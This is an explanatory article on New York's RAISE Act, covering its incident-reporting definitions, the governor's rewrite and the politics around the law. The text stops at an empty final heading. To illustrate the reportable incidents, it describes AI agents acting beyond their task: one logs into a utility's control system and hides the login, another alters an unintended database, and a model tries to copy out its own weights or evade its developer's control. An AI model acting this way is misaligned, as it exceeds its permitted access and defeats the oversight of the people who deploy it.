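# New York's RAISE Act and the safety incidents it makes AI developers report

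## The law, its sponsors and its basic terms

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York State law that regulates the companies that build the most powerful AI models. Among other things, it requires them to tell the state when something goes seriously wrong with a model. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 required reports of "safety incidents", which could include events that hurt nobody. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers rewrite it. The rewritten law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires reports of "critical safety incidents", a narrower category in which three of the four kinds involve actual harm.

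Both versions have the same name and are in Article 44-B of the General Business Law, so they are easy to confuse. The June 2025 text is the bill that the legislature passed and Hochul signed. The final text is its replacement, which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026.

### The sponsors and their four demands

Two Democrats, Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, sponsored the law. Bores, a former data scientist with a master's degree in computer science, has represented Manhattan's Upper East Side in the Assembly since 2023.

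Bores drew on SB 1047, an AI safety bill by California State Senator Scott Wiener that the state's legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Government Technology's *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill* reports that Bores wanted to bring back some of the California bill's ideas in New York. MultiState's *The RAISE Act* (2025), a newsletter from a firm that tracks state legislation, notes that he used the same computing and cost thresholds as the last version of SB 1047.

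In a memo accompanying the bill, Bores wrote that AI labs need to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. He called this "the bare minimum that New Yorkers expect". He wrote that the bill was meant to "reduce the chance that AI, intentionally or unintentionally, kills us all", and he left other worries about AI to other legislation.

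Many of the big AI companies had already promised to write safety plans, so the sponsors had to explain why the state should require them. Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, pointed out that no law held the companies to those promises, and argued that a legal duty would remove the incentive to cut corners for profit. The senator compared the bill to seatbelts and airbags. Bores made a similar case in Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, citing data security as a precedent. New York sets minimum standards there, and the attorney general sues companies that miss them. Bores conceded that AI companies know their own best practices better than regulators do, but argued that without enforcement, competition pushes everyone's standards down.

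Two of the four demands were still in the bill when the legislature voted on June 12, 2025. The safety plan had become a written "safety and security protocol", which a developer had to publish, with redactions, before deploying a model. Incident disclosure had become a duty to report incidents within 72 hours. The other two demands, outside review and protection for employees, were still in the version that the New York State Senate printed on June 3. That version required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish the auditor's report. It also barred them from retaliating against employees who warned the company or the attorney general of a serious risk. The June 9 version contained neither provision.

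MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that Bores's office explained the removal of the employee protections by saying that New York's labor law already covered most, if not all, of the same conduct. The newsletter adds that California's AI safety law protects whistleblowers and that most of the major developers are in California. Losing the New York protections may therefore matter less than it seems. The dropped audit requirement is harder to replace. The final text makes large developers describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, which is much weaker than requiring them to hire an auditor. Illinois has since required third-party safety auditors, in a 2026 law that a California State Senate release describes as the first in the United States to do so.

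### From bill to law

Bores introduced the Assembly bill, A6453, on March 5, 2025, and Gounardes introduced the Senate version, S6953, on March 27. BillTrack50's *NY A06453* lists 48 sponsors for the Assembly bill, a few of them Republicans. Both houses passed the bill on June 12. PRIA's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models* records a Senate vote of 58 to 1, which fits the "near-unanimous vote" reported at the time in Andrews's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. The legislature did not deliver the bill to Hochul until December 9, and she signed it on December 19.

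By then California had enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which is Wiener's successor to SB 1047. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Most of the definitions in New York's final text come from SB 53.

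New York borrowed from California's law through a procedure called a chapter amendment. A governor who likes only part of a bill can negotiate changes with the sponsor and the legislative leaders, instead of vetoing the bill or accepting it as it stands. If they agree, the governor signs the original bill and the legislature passes a second one containing the changes. According to MultiState, these can range from a technical correction to a substantial dilution. In this case, after a hard negotiation over how much of California's law to adopt, the chapter amendment (S8828 in the State Senate and A9449 in the Assembly) repealed all of Article 44-B and replaced it. Lawmakers introduced the amendment in January 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was signed by governor* gives March 27 as the date Hochul signed it.

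Under this procedure, there is a period when the signed law is one that everyone involved has already agreed to replace. The June 2025 text was to take effect 90 days after becoming law, on March 19, 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act enters into force* lists an entry into force on that day. On paper, the text was in force for about a week, until the chapter amendment, signed on March 27, moved the effective date to January 1, 2027, the same day the replacement takes effect.

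Descriptions of "the RAISE Act" from this period can refer to either the June 2025 text or the chapter amendment that replaced it. The sponsors' announcement of the signing, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate), describes the duties in the agreed replacement, although Hochul had just signed the original. By contrast, *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, an entry in the legal database AGORA, gives December 19, 2025 as the date of enactment and lists a ban on deploying models that pose critical harm risks, which the amendment removed. A summary that mentions "critical harm" or a $100 million spending threshold is usually describing the repealed June 2025 text.

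### Frontier models and their weights

An AI model of the kind these laws concern is, in practice, a very large collection of numbers called model weights. During training, the developer feeds the model data and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. The statute defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs.

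The amount of arithmetic used to train a model is a rough guide to how capable it is likely to be. Both texts therefore set the threshold for a "frontier model" above 10^26 computing operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. The final text, published as New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), also requires the model to be a foundation model, meaning one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A highly specialized scientific model would probably not qualify, however much computing went into it. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

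Weights matter for incident reporting because they are files that can be copied. Ordinarily, customers use a frontier model through the developer's servers, where the developer can watch for misuse, filter requests, close accounts or withdraw the model. Someone who has copied the weights and has enough suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's involvement, train it further to remove its refusals, and pass it on. The developer has no reliable way to delete the copies or learn how many exist. Any harm may come long after the theft, or never, so lawmakers writing a reporting rule have to decide whether developers should report the theft itself or only the harm.

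### Who the law covers

The June 2025 text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined a "large developer" as one that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million in total on computing to train such models. A frontier model had to be trained using more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing, priced at average published cloud rates for the final training run.

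The earlier text also covered some models made by distillation, a technique in which a developer uses a larger model, or its outputs, to train a smaller one with similar abilities. A model distilled from a frontier model counted as a frontier model itself if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. The final text has no such clause, so a distilled model counts only if its own training passes 10^26 operations. Distillation is attractive to developers because it needs much less computing.

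The final text has two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the clause on civil penalties applies only to large ones. A smaller company that did not report an incident would therefore break the law without facing a fine under that clause.

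MultiState judges that both versions cover the most advanced developers, which is surely right for today's biggest companies. The versions differ in less typical cases. A young company that had raised billions from investors, spent $300 million training a frontier model and sold almost nothing would have been a large developer under the June 2025 text, with every duty in the bill. Under the final text it must report incidents, but it need not publish a safety framework and the penalty clause does not apply to it. However, if the price of 10^26 operations falls below $100 million, a model trained at that price would still be a frontier model under the final text, though the June 2025 definition would have excluded it.

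Both texts apply only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and both exempt accredited universities doing academic research. The final text also exempts Empire AI, the state's research computing consortium.

### Critical harm and catastrophic risk

Each text also uses a term to set its threshold for severity. The June 2025 text used "critical harm", and the final text uses "catastrophic risk". These terms matter because each definition of a reportable incident refers to one of them.

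| | Critical harm (June 2025 text) | Catastrophic risk (final text) |
|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Financial damage | At least $1 billion, to rights in money or property | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property; a fall in the value of equity does not count |
| Must come from a single incident | No | Yes |
| Weapons route | Creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Expert-level assistance in creating or releasing such a weapon |
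| Autonomous conduct route | An AI model, with no meaningful human intervention, does something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it | A frontier model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it |
| Loss of control route | None | The model evades the control of its developer or user |

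Critical harm is a harm that has happened, while catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute to one. The final text roughly halves the number of victims required, so it looks stricter when only the casualty figures are compared, as short summaries tend to do. But it also requires the harm to come from a single incident, which makes it narrower. Suppose a model, acting on its own, commits thousands of separate frauds that add up to $1 billion. That total could have amounted to critical harm, but it is hard to see how it would meet the final text's threshold unless someone could argue that the whole series was one incident. The final text also lists fewer crimes, omitting arson, for example.

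The two texts also treat human misuse differently. Suppose a terrorist uses a model's help to build a biological weapon that kills people. Under the June 2025 text, the deaths counted as critical harm only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in them, the terrorist's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable consequence of those activities, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented the deaths. The final text drops that test and instead requires the model's help to be expert-level. Information does not count as such help if it is publicly accessible, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model.

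The clearest addition is the model that evades its developer's control. The June 2025 text mentioned this possibility only among the things a developer's safety testing had to examine, not as a route to critical harm. If a model had evaded control and caused a disaster without anyone using a weapon, the disaster would have qualified only if the model's conduct matched a crime, including the state of mind that the crime requires of a human. Criminal law has rarely had to consider what it would mean for a model to be reckless. Under the final text, evasion of control is enough regardless of the model's state of mind, provided the risk is foreseeable and material and the potential harm is large enough.

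## What the June 2025 bill made developers report

The June 2025 bill required large developers to tell the state about every "safety incident" affecting a frontier model. Section 1420(13) of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) defined a safety incident to include any "known incidence of critical harm", meaning a disaster that had already happened and that the developer knew about. The definition also covered four kinds of event, even if they hurt no one, when they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm".

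The words about known harm were added late. An earlier State Senate print, S6953-A, had only the four kinds of incident. Open States, a site that tracks state bills, dates the Assembly's final print to June 9, three days before the vote. Without the added words, a developer could have argued that some disasters were not reportable. An event that killed many people would be hard to fit into any of the four kinds if an authorized user got exactly what they asked for, the controls worked as designed and nobody gained access to the model's weights.

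### The four kinds of event

One kind of incident was a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". This mostly concerns agents, which are models that take actions such as sending messages or running code. Suppose someone asks an agent to find a time for a meeting, and it also emails a client to apologize for the delay. Nobody requested the email, but the developer would not have to report it, because it isn't evidence that a hundred people are now more likely to die. Suppose instead that an agent tidying up code finds a password for a water utility's control system, logs in and deletes the record of the login. The developer would probably have to report this even if the utility suffered no damage, because a model that does this once may do it again with worse results.

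The bill did not define "user", so it is unclear whether a researcher testing a model inside the company counts as one. It also did not limit the reporting duty to models on the market, so an event in a laboratory test could qualify.

Another kind of incident was the theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, escape or unauthorized access of the model weights. "Escape" presumably means that the model copies itself out. If an engineer opens a folder of weights without permission and the logs show that nothing was copied out, the access is unauthorized but is weak evidence about the risk of a disaster. If an intruder copies the full weights of a model that gave useful weapons advice in the company's own tests, the theft is reportable on the day the company discovers it, even if the thief never runs the model. A developer that published its weights on purpose would not have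 to report the release, since only inadvertent releases counted.

The list also included the "critical failure of any technical or administrative controls." For example, a faulty update might switch off the filter that blocks questions about dangerous pathogens. The developer would not have to report this if the filter was down for ten minutes and the logs showed that nobody asked such a question, but would have to if it was down for three days and several users received detailed instructions for growing a pathogen.

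The remaining kind of incident was "unauthorized use of a frontier model". On its own, this phrase would cover a student who borrows a sibling's paid account. With the evidence requirement, it would exclude the student but still cover someone who uses stolen login details to get a model's help with a nerve agent.

### What counts as an increased risk

Both events in each pair fit the description of that kind of incident, and only the evidence threshold separates them. Bores relied on the threshold to defend the definition on Nathan Labenz's podcast *The Cognitive Revolution* before the vote. Labenz suspected that the clause on autonomous behavior was "being triggered a lot in the world today". Some users had reported that Anthropic's model Claude, while editing their software, had replaced an OpenAI model with Claude. A coding agent used by a friend of Labenz had hit an obstacle, tried another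 route and altered a database the friend had not meant to change.

Bores conceded that such events might meet the clause by itself, but said a developer had to report them only if they increased the risk of critical harm. He said it would not count if a janitor saw the code because an employee forgot to log out, but it would if China stole the code.

Those examples are easy because they are so far apart. For cases in between, a developer would need a baseline for measuring the increase in risk, and the text gave none. Suppose a model in a sealed test environment tries and fails to send its weights to an outside server. The attempt has not raised the actual risk, since the model already had the same tendencies, but the developer has learned that the risk is higher than it thought. Because the text required only evidence of an increased risk, the developer's previous estimate seems a more natural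 baseline than the actual risk before the attempt, and the failed attempt would then be reportable.

Under this reading, a developer that had already warned that its model often tries to escape could treat the next attempt as nothing new and not report it, while an overconfident competitor would have to report its model's first attempt. Comparing the risk with a world without the model would avoid this problem, but then almost any event involving a dangerous model might qualify as a safety incident.

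The text also didn't specify how large the increase had to be. Bores spoke of a "real risk", but the definition had no word like "real". Read literally, it covered an event that raised the chance of critical harm from one in a million to two in a million, if anyone could demonstrate the change. Nobody can measure such probabilities that finely, so "demonstrable" would probably have excluded most small increases. It is less clear that the law should ignore them, because, as Labenz pointed out, a 1 in 100,000 chance of a pandemic that kills ten million people amounts to 100 expected deaths.

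### The wording's origin in California

Bores took most of the definition from SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, which used the term "artificial intelligence safety incident" and listed the same four kinds in the same order. California's drafters had changed how the bill excluded trivial events. The version introduced in February 2024, California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), put separate limits on three of the four kinds. The version that passed in August, California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), applied a single test of increased risk to all four.

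| | SB 1047, February 2024 | SB 1047, August 2024 | RAISE Act, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for all four kinds | None | The incident "demonstrably increases the risk" of critical harm | The incident gives "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm |
| Autonomous behavior | A "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" that no user requested | Any behavior that no user requested | As in August 2024 |
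| Weights | Theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access or escape | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Failure of controls | Only controls on access to a hazardous capability | Technical or administrative controls generally | As in August 2024 |
| Unauthorized use | Only of a hazardous capability | Only to cause or materially enable critical harm | Any |
| Known critical harm | Not listed separately | Not listed separately | Listed separately |

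A "hazardous capability" was, roughly, an ability to help cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. An intermediate draft that the California Legislature printed on June 5, 2024 applied a risk test only to autonomous behavior, which had to "materially" increase the risk that someone would use a hazardous capability. The word "materially" would have helped clarify how large the increase had to be, but neither the August version nor the New York bill included it.

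New York's version was broader than SB 1047, the one that passed in California. It added known critical harm and dropped the limit on unauthorized use, although the evidence threshold made up for most of the second change. Under SB 1047, the incident itself had to increase the risk, so a developer could have argued that the failed escape from a sealed test environment did not count, because it left the world as safe as before. The New York wording also covers events that only reveal a danger. That seems the better choice for a law meant to give early warning, though it also creates the uncertainty about the baseline.

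### The 72-hour clock

A developer had to report a safety incident to the attorney general and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services within 72 hours of learning of the incident, or of learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one had occurred. SB 1047 had the same deadline and the same two triggers. The report had to give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualified as a safety incident, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened.

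To see how the triggers differ, suppose the June 2025 text had stayed in force and an intruder copied a dangerous model's weights on Monday, February 1, 2027. Nobody at the company notices, so the reporting period does not start. On Thursday morning an alarm flags a large data transfer, which could be a routine backup, and an engineer begins to check. At 4 p.m. on Friday the engineer finds that the data went to an unknown address and that the files match the model's weights. The company now has enough facts for a reasonable belief, so its report is due at 4 p.m. on Monday, February 8, because the weekend counts. If the company waits for an outside security firm to confirm the theft on Tuesday, it misses the deadline.

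A court would be unlikely to accept the argument that a company could choose the later of the two triggers because they were joined by "or", because the reasonable-belief trigger would then hardly ever matter.

The final text, in New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), keeps the 72-hour deadline and the reasonable-belief trigger, but replaces "learning of" an incident with "a determination that" one has occurred. On its own, this change would favor developers, because a company can delay a determination while its lawyers review the facts. The reasonable-belief trigger limits that delay because it depends on what the company knows, not on what it has decided. In the example, the deadline would still be Monday if the theft were reportable at all. The final text also lets a developer amend its report as it learns more, which makes it easier to report before an investigation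 is complete.

### The case for reporting before harm

Most of the disagreement about the definition comes down to whether developers should have to report events that hurt nobody. The case for it rests on four premises:

1. Smaller warning events tend to come before disasters.
2. Often only the developer can see them.
3. Developers will not reliably disclose them voluntarily.
4. Early notice lets the state do something useful.

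Theft fits the idea of a warning event best. A thief has to copy the weights before misusing them, so some time always passes between the theft and the harm. When the bill passed, Gounardes said it would require disclosure if a malicious actor stole a dangerous model, or if a model was behaving dangerously. Dangerous behavior is a less reliable warning, because a model might do thousands of odd things that cause no harm and then cause serious harm without any obvious sign beforehand.

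Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised similar objections in a thread on X in June 2025. He called the definition "extremely broad/unclear" and the 72-hour deadline very short, and predicted unnecessary reports that would distract from the big issues. THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) lists "overly short notice periods for incident reporting" among the company's remaining concerns about an earlier bill, California's SB 1047.

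Bores replied that financial firms already had the same deadline for cyber incidents and that the initial report only had to be short. This is a good answer to concerns about workload, but companies would still have an incentive to report too much. A missed report could bring a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation, while an unnecessary one would cost very little, so a cautious legal department would report doubtful cases. Still, Labenz estimated that the bill would cover only about ten companies. If each sent a report every week, the state would receive around 500 a year, which a small team could read.

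Vagueness is the harder part of Clark's complaint. Trade groups also called the bill vague, but they meant other provisions. NetChoice's *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* (2025) used the word about liability for misuse. R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), a letter from NetChoice, R Street and six other organizations, attacked audits, testing and liability without mentioning the incident definition. Bores answered on the podcast that the bill would largely rely on each company's judgment about what created a real risk. That should reassure a company worried about being punished for an honest mistake, but it would also let a company that wanted to keep quiet say that, in its judgment, the event didn't show a real risk.

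The premise that only developers can see warning events is true of stolen weights and internal tests, but much less so of agents that customers use. Labenz, for example, heard about the altered database from the friend whose agent had altered it. The final text partly allows for this by letting members of the public report incidents too.

The sponsors argued that competition leads companies to break disclosure promises they have no legal duty to keep. Labenz said on the podcast that outside groups that test models are careful about what they say in public because they depend on the companies for access. The public may therefore not learn of a warning event even when outsiders do. The AI Alliance, an association that promotes open-source AI, objected that a "reporting and compliance bureaucracy" would distract companies from the work they already do on risk. Long safety documents may do that,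 but a report with a date, some reasons and a short description is a small distraction. Outside New York, the expert group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 also recommended incident reporting as a near-term priority, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. That recommendation does not settle whether harmless events should count.

The premise about early notice is the weakest, at least for this bill, because the text did not require either agency to review a report, warn anyone or investigate. The attorney general could have asked a court to stop a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and an incident report might have supplied the evidence. A court order would be of little use against stolen weights, since the thief would presumably ignore it. The state could still have alerted the police, hospitals or other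 likely targets, but officials would have had to work out how themselves.

Reporting also gives the state sensitive information. To explain why a theft qualified, a company might have to describe what the stolen model could do or how the thief got in. The June 2025 text let developers redact the safety protocols they published, but it did not exempt incident reports from New York's public-records law. That law's general exceptions, such as the one for trade secrets, might have protected some details. The final text explicitly exempts the reports.

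## The opposition and the governor's rewrite

After the near-unanimous vote in June 2025, the RAISE Act still needed Hochul's signature, and its opponents spent the rest of the year urging her to veto it or demand changes. On June 17, five days after the vote, two technology trade associations asked for a veto. NetChoice sent a letter with five objections, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025) argued that the bill would hold developers responsible for what other people did with their models. A day later Tech:NYC (2025), the New York industry's lobbying group, warned that this and several other well-intentioned bills "would squander our state's position as a leader in AI".

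By October, the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent more than $100,000 on digital ads against the RAISE Act and other New York bills, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reports that Alphabet and Meta also concentrated their lobbying on bills like the RAISE Act. The AI Alliance, which includes universities as well as companies, ran its own ads late in the year. They cost between $17,000 and $25,000 and possibly reached more than two million people, according to Field (2025) in *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*.

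Labor groups, some startups and investors, and AI researchers including Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill. Transformer cites a poll in which 84% of New Yorkers backed it, though few of them probably knew much about its contents. In December the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, organized dozens of parents to ask Hochul to sign the bill with minimal changes.

Bores told Transformer that he had shown the leading AI companies a draft about a year before, and that some had engaged with it substantively. He complained that certain California venture capital groups had declined to suggest edits and then paid for a campaign to kill the bill.

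### The objections and the replies

NetChoice's first objection was that AI is a national business and that companies would face "a fractured and potentially contradictory web of state laws". Bores, one of the bill's sponsors, agreed that a federal law would be best but said that "the optimal version is one that exists". Gounardes, another sponsor, said that Congress couldn't "legislate its way out of a paper bag".

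In June 2025 the conflict was still hypothetical, because no other state had a comparable law on frontier models. It became more concrete in September, when California enacted SB 53. Even then, the two laws would mostly have overlapped rather than conflicted. For example, a company that reported an incident within New York's 72 hours would also meet California's 15-day deadline. The main burden would have been checking every event against two definitions, a nuisance but manageable for companies that spend over $100 million on training.

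Opponents also said the bill would drive AI business out of New York. The AI Alliance predicted that developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, would forbid New York companies from using them, and that those companies would then have to pay for an alternative or use a worse model. In Route Fifty's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025), Gounardes again answered with the seatbelt comparison.

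The bill's scope mostly answers the objection that businesses would leave, which the analogy does not address. The bill covered any frontier model deployed in New York, so a developer could not avoid the law by moving an office to New Jersey. It would have had to stop serving New York customers, which seems a lot to give up to avoid a safety plan and some incident reports. The AI Alliance had a better case on open models, whose developers cannot monitor misuse or withdraw a model after release. A ban on deploying models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm would therefore burden them more.

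The objection about smaller firms was weaker. American Innovators Network's *Protect New York's Tech Economy* warned that the bill would hand much of the market to "entrenched tech companies". R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a letter from trade groups and think tanks, pointed to the state's more than 2,000 AI startups. The bill could have covered hardly any of them, because a company that builds a drug-discovery tool on someone else's model has not spent $100 million training its own. Transformer's example of a company without revenue that the bill might cover is Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, which is not a typical startup. Startups that use open models could still have suffered indirectly if developers had stopped releasing them, as the AI Alliance predicted.

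The coalition objected to fines that rose with a company's computing costs and headcount. By the time of the vote, the bill instead capped fines at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Anthropic's Jack Clark worried that the state might penalize a company for a deficient safety plan without first giving it a chance to correct the plan. The size of the fine matters because the sponsors wanted enforcement to outweigh the pressure to cut corners. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $10 million fine is 2% of a year's sales and a $1 million fine is 0.2%, but even the larger fine is minor for the biggest developers.

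NetChoice also objected on First Amendment grounds, arguing that requiring developers to describe how a model might cause harm compels speech. It cited a 2024 federal appeals court opinion in its own case against a California law. The objection applies about as well to the final text, which also requires developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk.

### The December negotiation

The legislature delivered the bill to Hochul on December 9, and she sent back a marked-up copy, or "redline", the same day. Lapowsky first reported, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, that the governor had replaced the whole bill with the text of SB 53, with minimal changes. Dayen, the executive editor of *The American Prospect*, reported that the redline extended the reporting deadline from 72 hours to 15 days and cut the maximum penalty to $1 million. It also removed the ban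 on deploying unreasonably risky models and replaced the test based on computing costs with one based on revenue.

Lapowsky's sources said this was more than Tech:NYC had asked for, since it had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's. They also doubted that copying SB 53 would achieve much. The largest developers already had to follow it, so the main effect would be to let New York's attorney general punish violations too. The redline also dropped the clause on distilled models, which supporters wanted so that the law would cover Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. "They just let China off the hook," one source said. That may overstate the loss, because the June 2025 text would have covered DeepSeek only if it had also spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models.

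The two sides disagreed about whether New York should match California's law or go further. Julie Samuels, the president of Tech:NYC, told WSHU (*Gov. Kathy Hochul wants to soften New York’s AI bill*, 2025) that every major tech company operates in both states, so matching laws would create "a de facto national standard". Bores called California's law a "good first step that states should build upon". Samuels was probably right that copying would produce uniformity sooner than Congress would. But if each state copies the first one to act, no state will require more than the first legislature was able to pass.

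For several days neither side moved. Legislative leaders considered an unmodified copy of SB 53 unacceptable. City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) cited sources who said a veto was likely if the redline was Hochul's final offer. On December 11, during the standoff, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Hochul objected to federal interference but acknowledged that the order was part of her decision-making.

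Hochul and lawmakers reached a deal in time for her to sign the bill on December 19. The text was still based on California's SB 53, but City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* lists several provisions that legislators won back. Developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it had occurred. Their safety plans would have to describe "in detail" how they handle risks, whereas SB 53 requires a description of how they approach risks. A new office in the Department of Financial Services would write rules and oversee the law. The maximum penalty for repeat violations rose to $3 million. The deal did not restore the deployment ban or the computing-cost test.

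| | June 2025 text | SB 53 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Attorney general and Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services | California's Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million for a first violation, $30 million for later ones | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
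| Ban on deploying unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No |
| Developer registration | No | No | Large frontier developers file a disclosure statement, renew it at least every two years and help pay for the office |

SB 53 and the final text both shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Registration is the only row in the table where the final text is stricter than the bill the legislature passed. A large frontier developer may not operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement, which must name its main owners and the people the state can contact. The change in who receives incident reports is less obviously an improvement. The attorney general brings the lawsuits but no longer receives the reports directly, and the new office only has to "consider" passing them on.

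Gounardes called the result "the strongest law in the country", and Bores said it proved that SB 53 was not the ceiling. Tech:NYC (2025) was pleased too, because the law now largely matched California's. Both sides had reason to be pleased, because the legislators had won back fast reporting but not the broader range of reportable incidents. In the New York State Senate announcement, the sponsors' list of improvements over SB 53 includes the 72-hour deadline and the reasonable-belief trigger but not the June 2025 definition of a safety incident. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, noted that industry had succeeded in "making only more egregious acts reportable". The final definition leaves out the theft of a model's weights if nobody is hurt, so the deadline does not apply to it.

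### Why Hochul wanted the changes

Hochul wrote in a message approving the bill that the original would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* quotes a press release in which she also praised the "unified benchmark" with California. These reasons closely match what the industry had been saying, but this does not show that she was insincere.

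Some people suspected that money had played a part. Leading the Future, a political committee with a16z funding, launched its first attack ad on Bores in the week of the redline, and one of Lapowsky's anonymous sources had a "gut reaction" that the committee had scared Hochul. Her spokesperson said that campaign donations have no impact on government decisions. Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, had recently held fundraisers for the governor, but Bores had also held one, which raised $250,000. None of this proves that money caused the rewrite. Hochul may have feared the industry's spending, but she also had a California law to copy, and the president was threatening to sue states that regulated AI.

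### Eight days in March

The June 2025 text appears to have been in force for the eight days before Hochul signed the chapter amendment, because the amendment does not backdate the postponement. If so, a company that discovered the theft of a dangerous model's weights on March 20 had to report it by March 23. This probably made no practical difference, because the attorney general would have had little reason to sue over a duty that lawmakers had already agreed to abolish.

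### The campaign against Bores

Bores had announced in October 2025 that he was running for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants a single federal framework in place of stronger state rules, made him its first major target. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* traces $50 million of the super PAC's money to a16z's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $25 million to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna.

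An Associated Press report in Newsday says that Leading the Future opposed the original RAISE Act but went along with the modified version. It still kept attacking Bores. Think Big, Leading the Future's affiliate for Democratic races, spent $8.16 million against him, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026).

Groups on the other side spent more than twice as much, $19 million according to Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026) and about $18 million according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026). The money came from Anthropic-funded groups and a committee financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen. Brad Carson, who runs one of the Anthropic-funded groups, objected to calling the race a fight between two companies, saying that his organization had raised $30 million elsewhere before Anthropic gave it $20 million. Wimbish reports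 that the Guardrails Alliance, a smaller committee with money from progressive groups, began with $250,000 of ads for Bores.

Bores lost the Democratic primary on June 23, 2026. With nearly all the votes counted that night, Assemblymember Micah Lasher had 39% and Bores had 35%. The result is a poor test of whether voters punish politicians for regulating AI, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. Lasher also had endorsements from Hochul and the retiring incumbent, Jerry Nadler, and $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg.

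Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, said in Axios's *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. By that account, the attacks made Bores a serious candidate, though the much larger sums on Bores's side must have helped. Bores lost to another sponsor of the same law, so if the attacks were meant to deter other politicians from regulating AI, the result was a weak deterrent.

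### Federal attempts to override state laws

As of late November 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main attempts so far as Trump's executive order, a White House framework for legislation and a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting. However, Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, proposed on November 19 that state laws more protective than the federal one should survive. Someone would then have to decide whether New York's law is more protective.

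## What developers must report from January 2027

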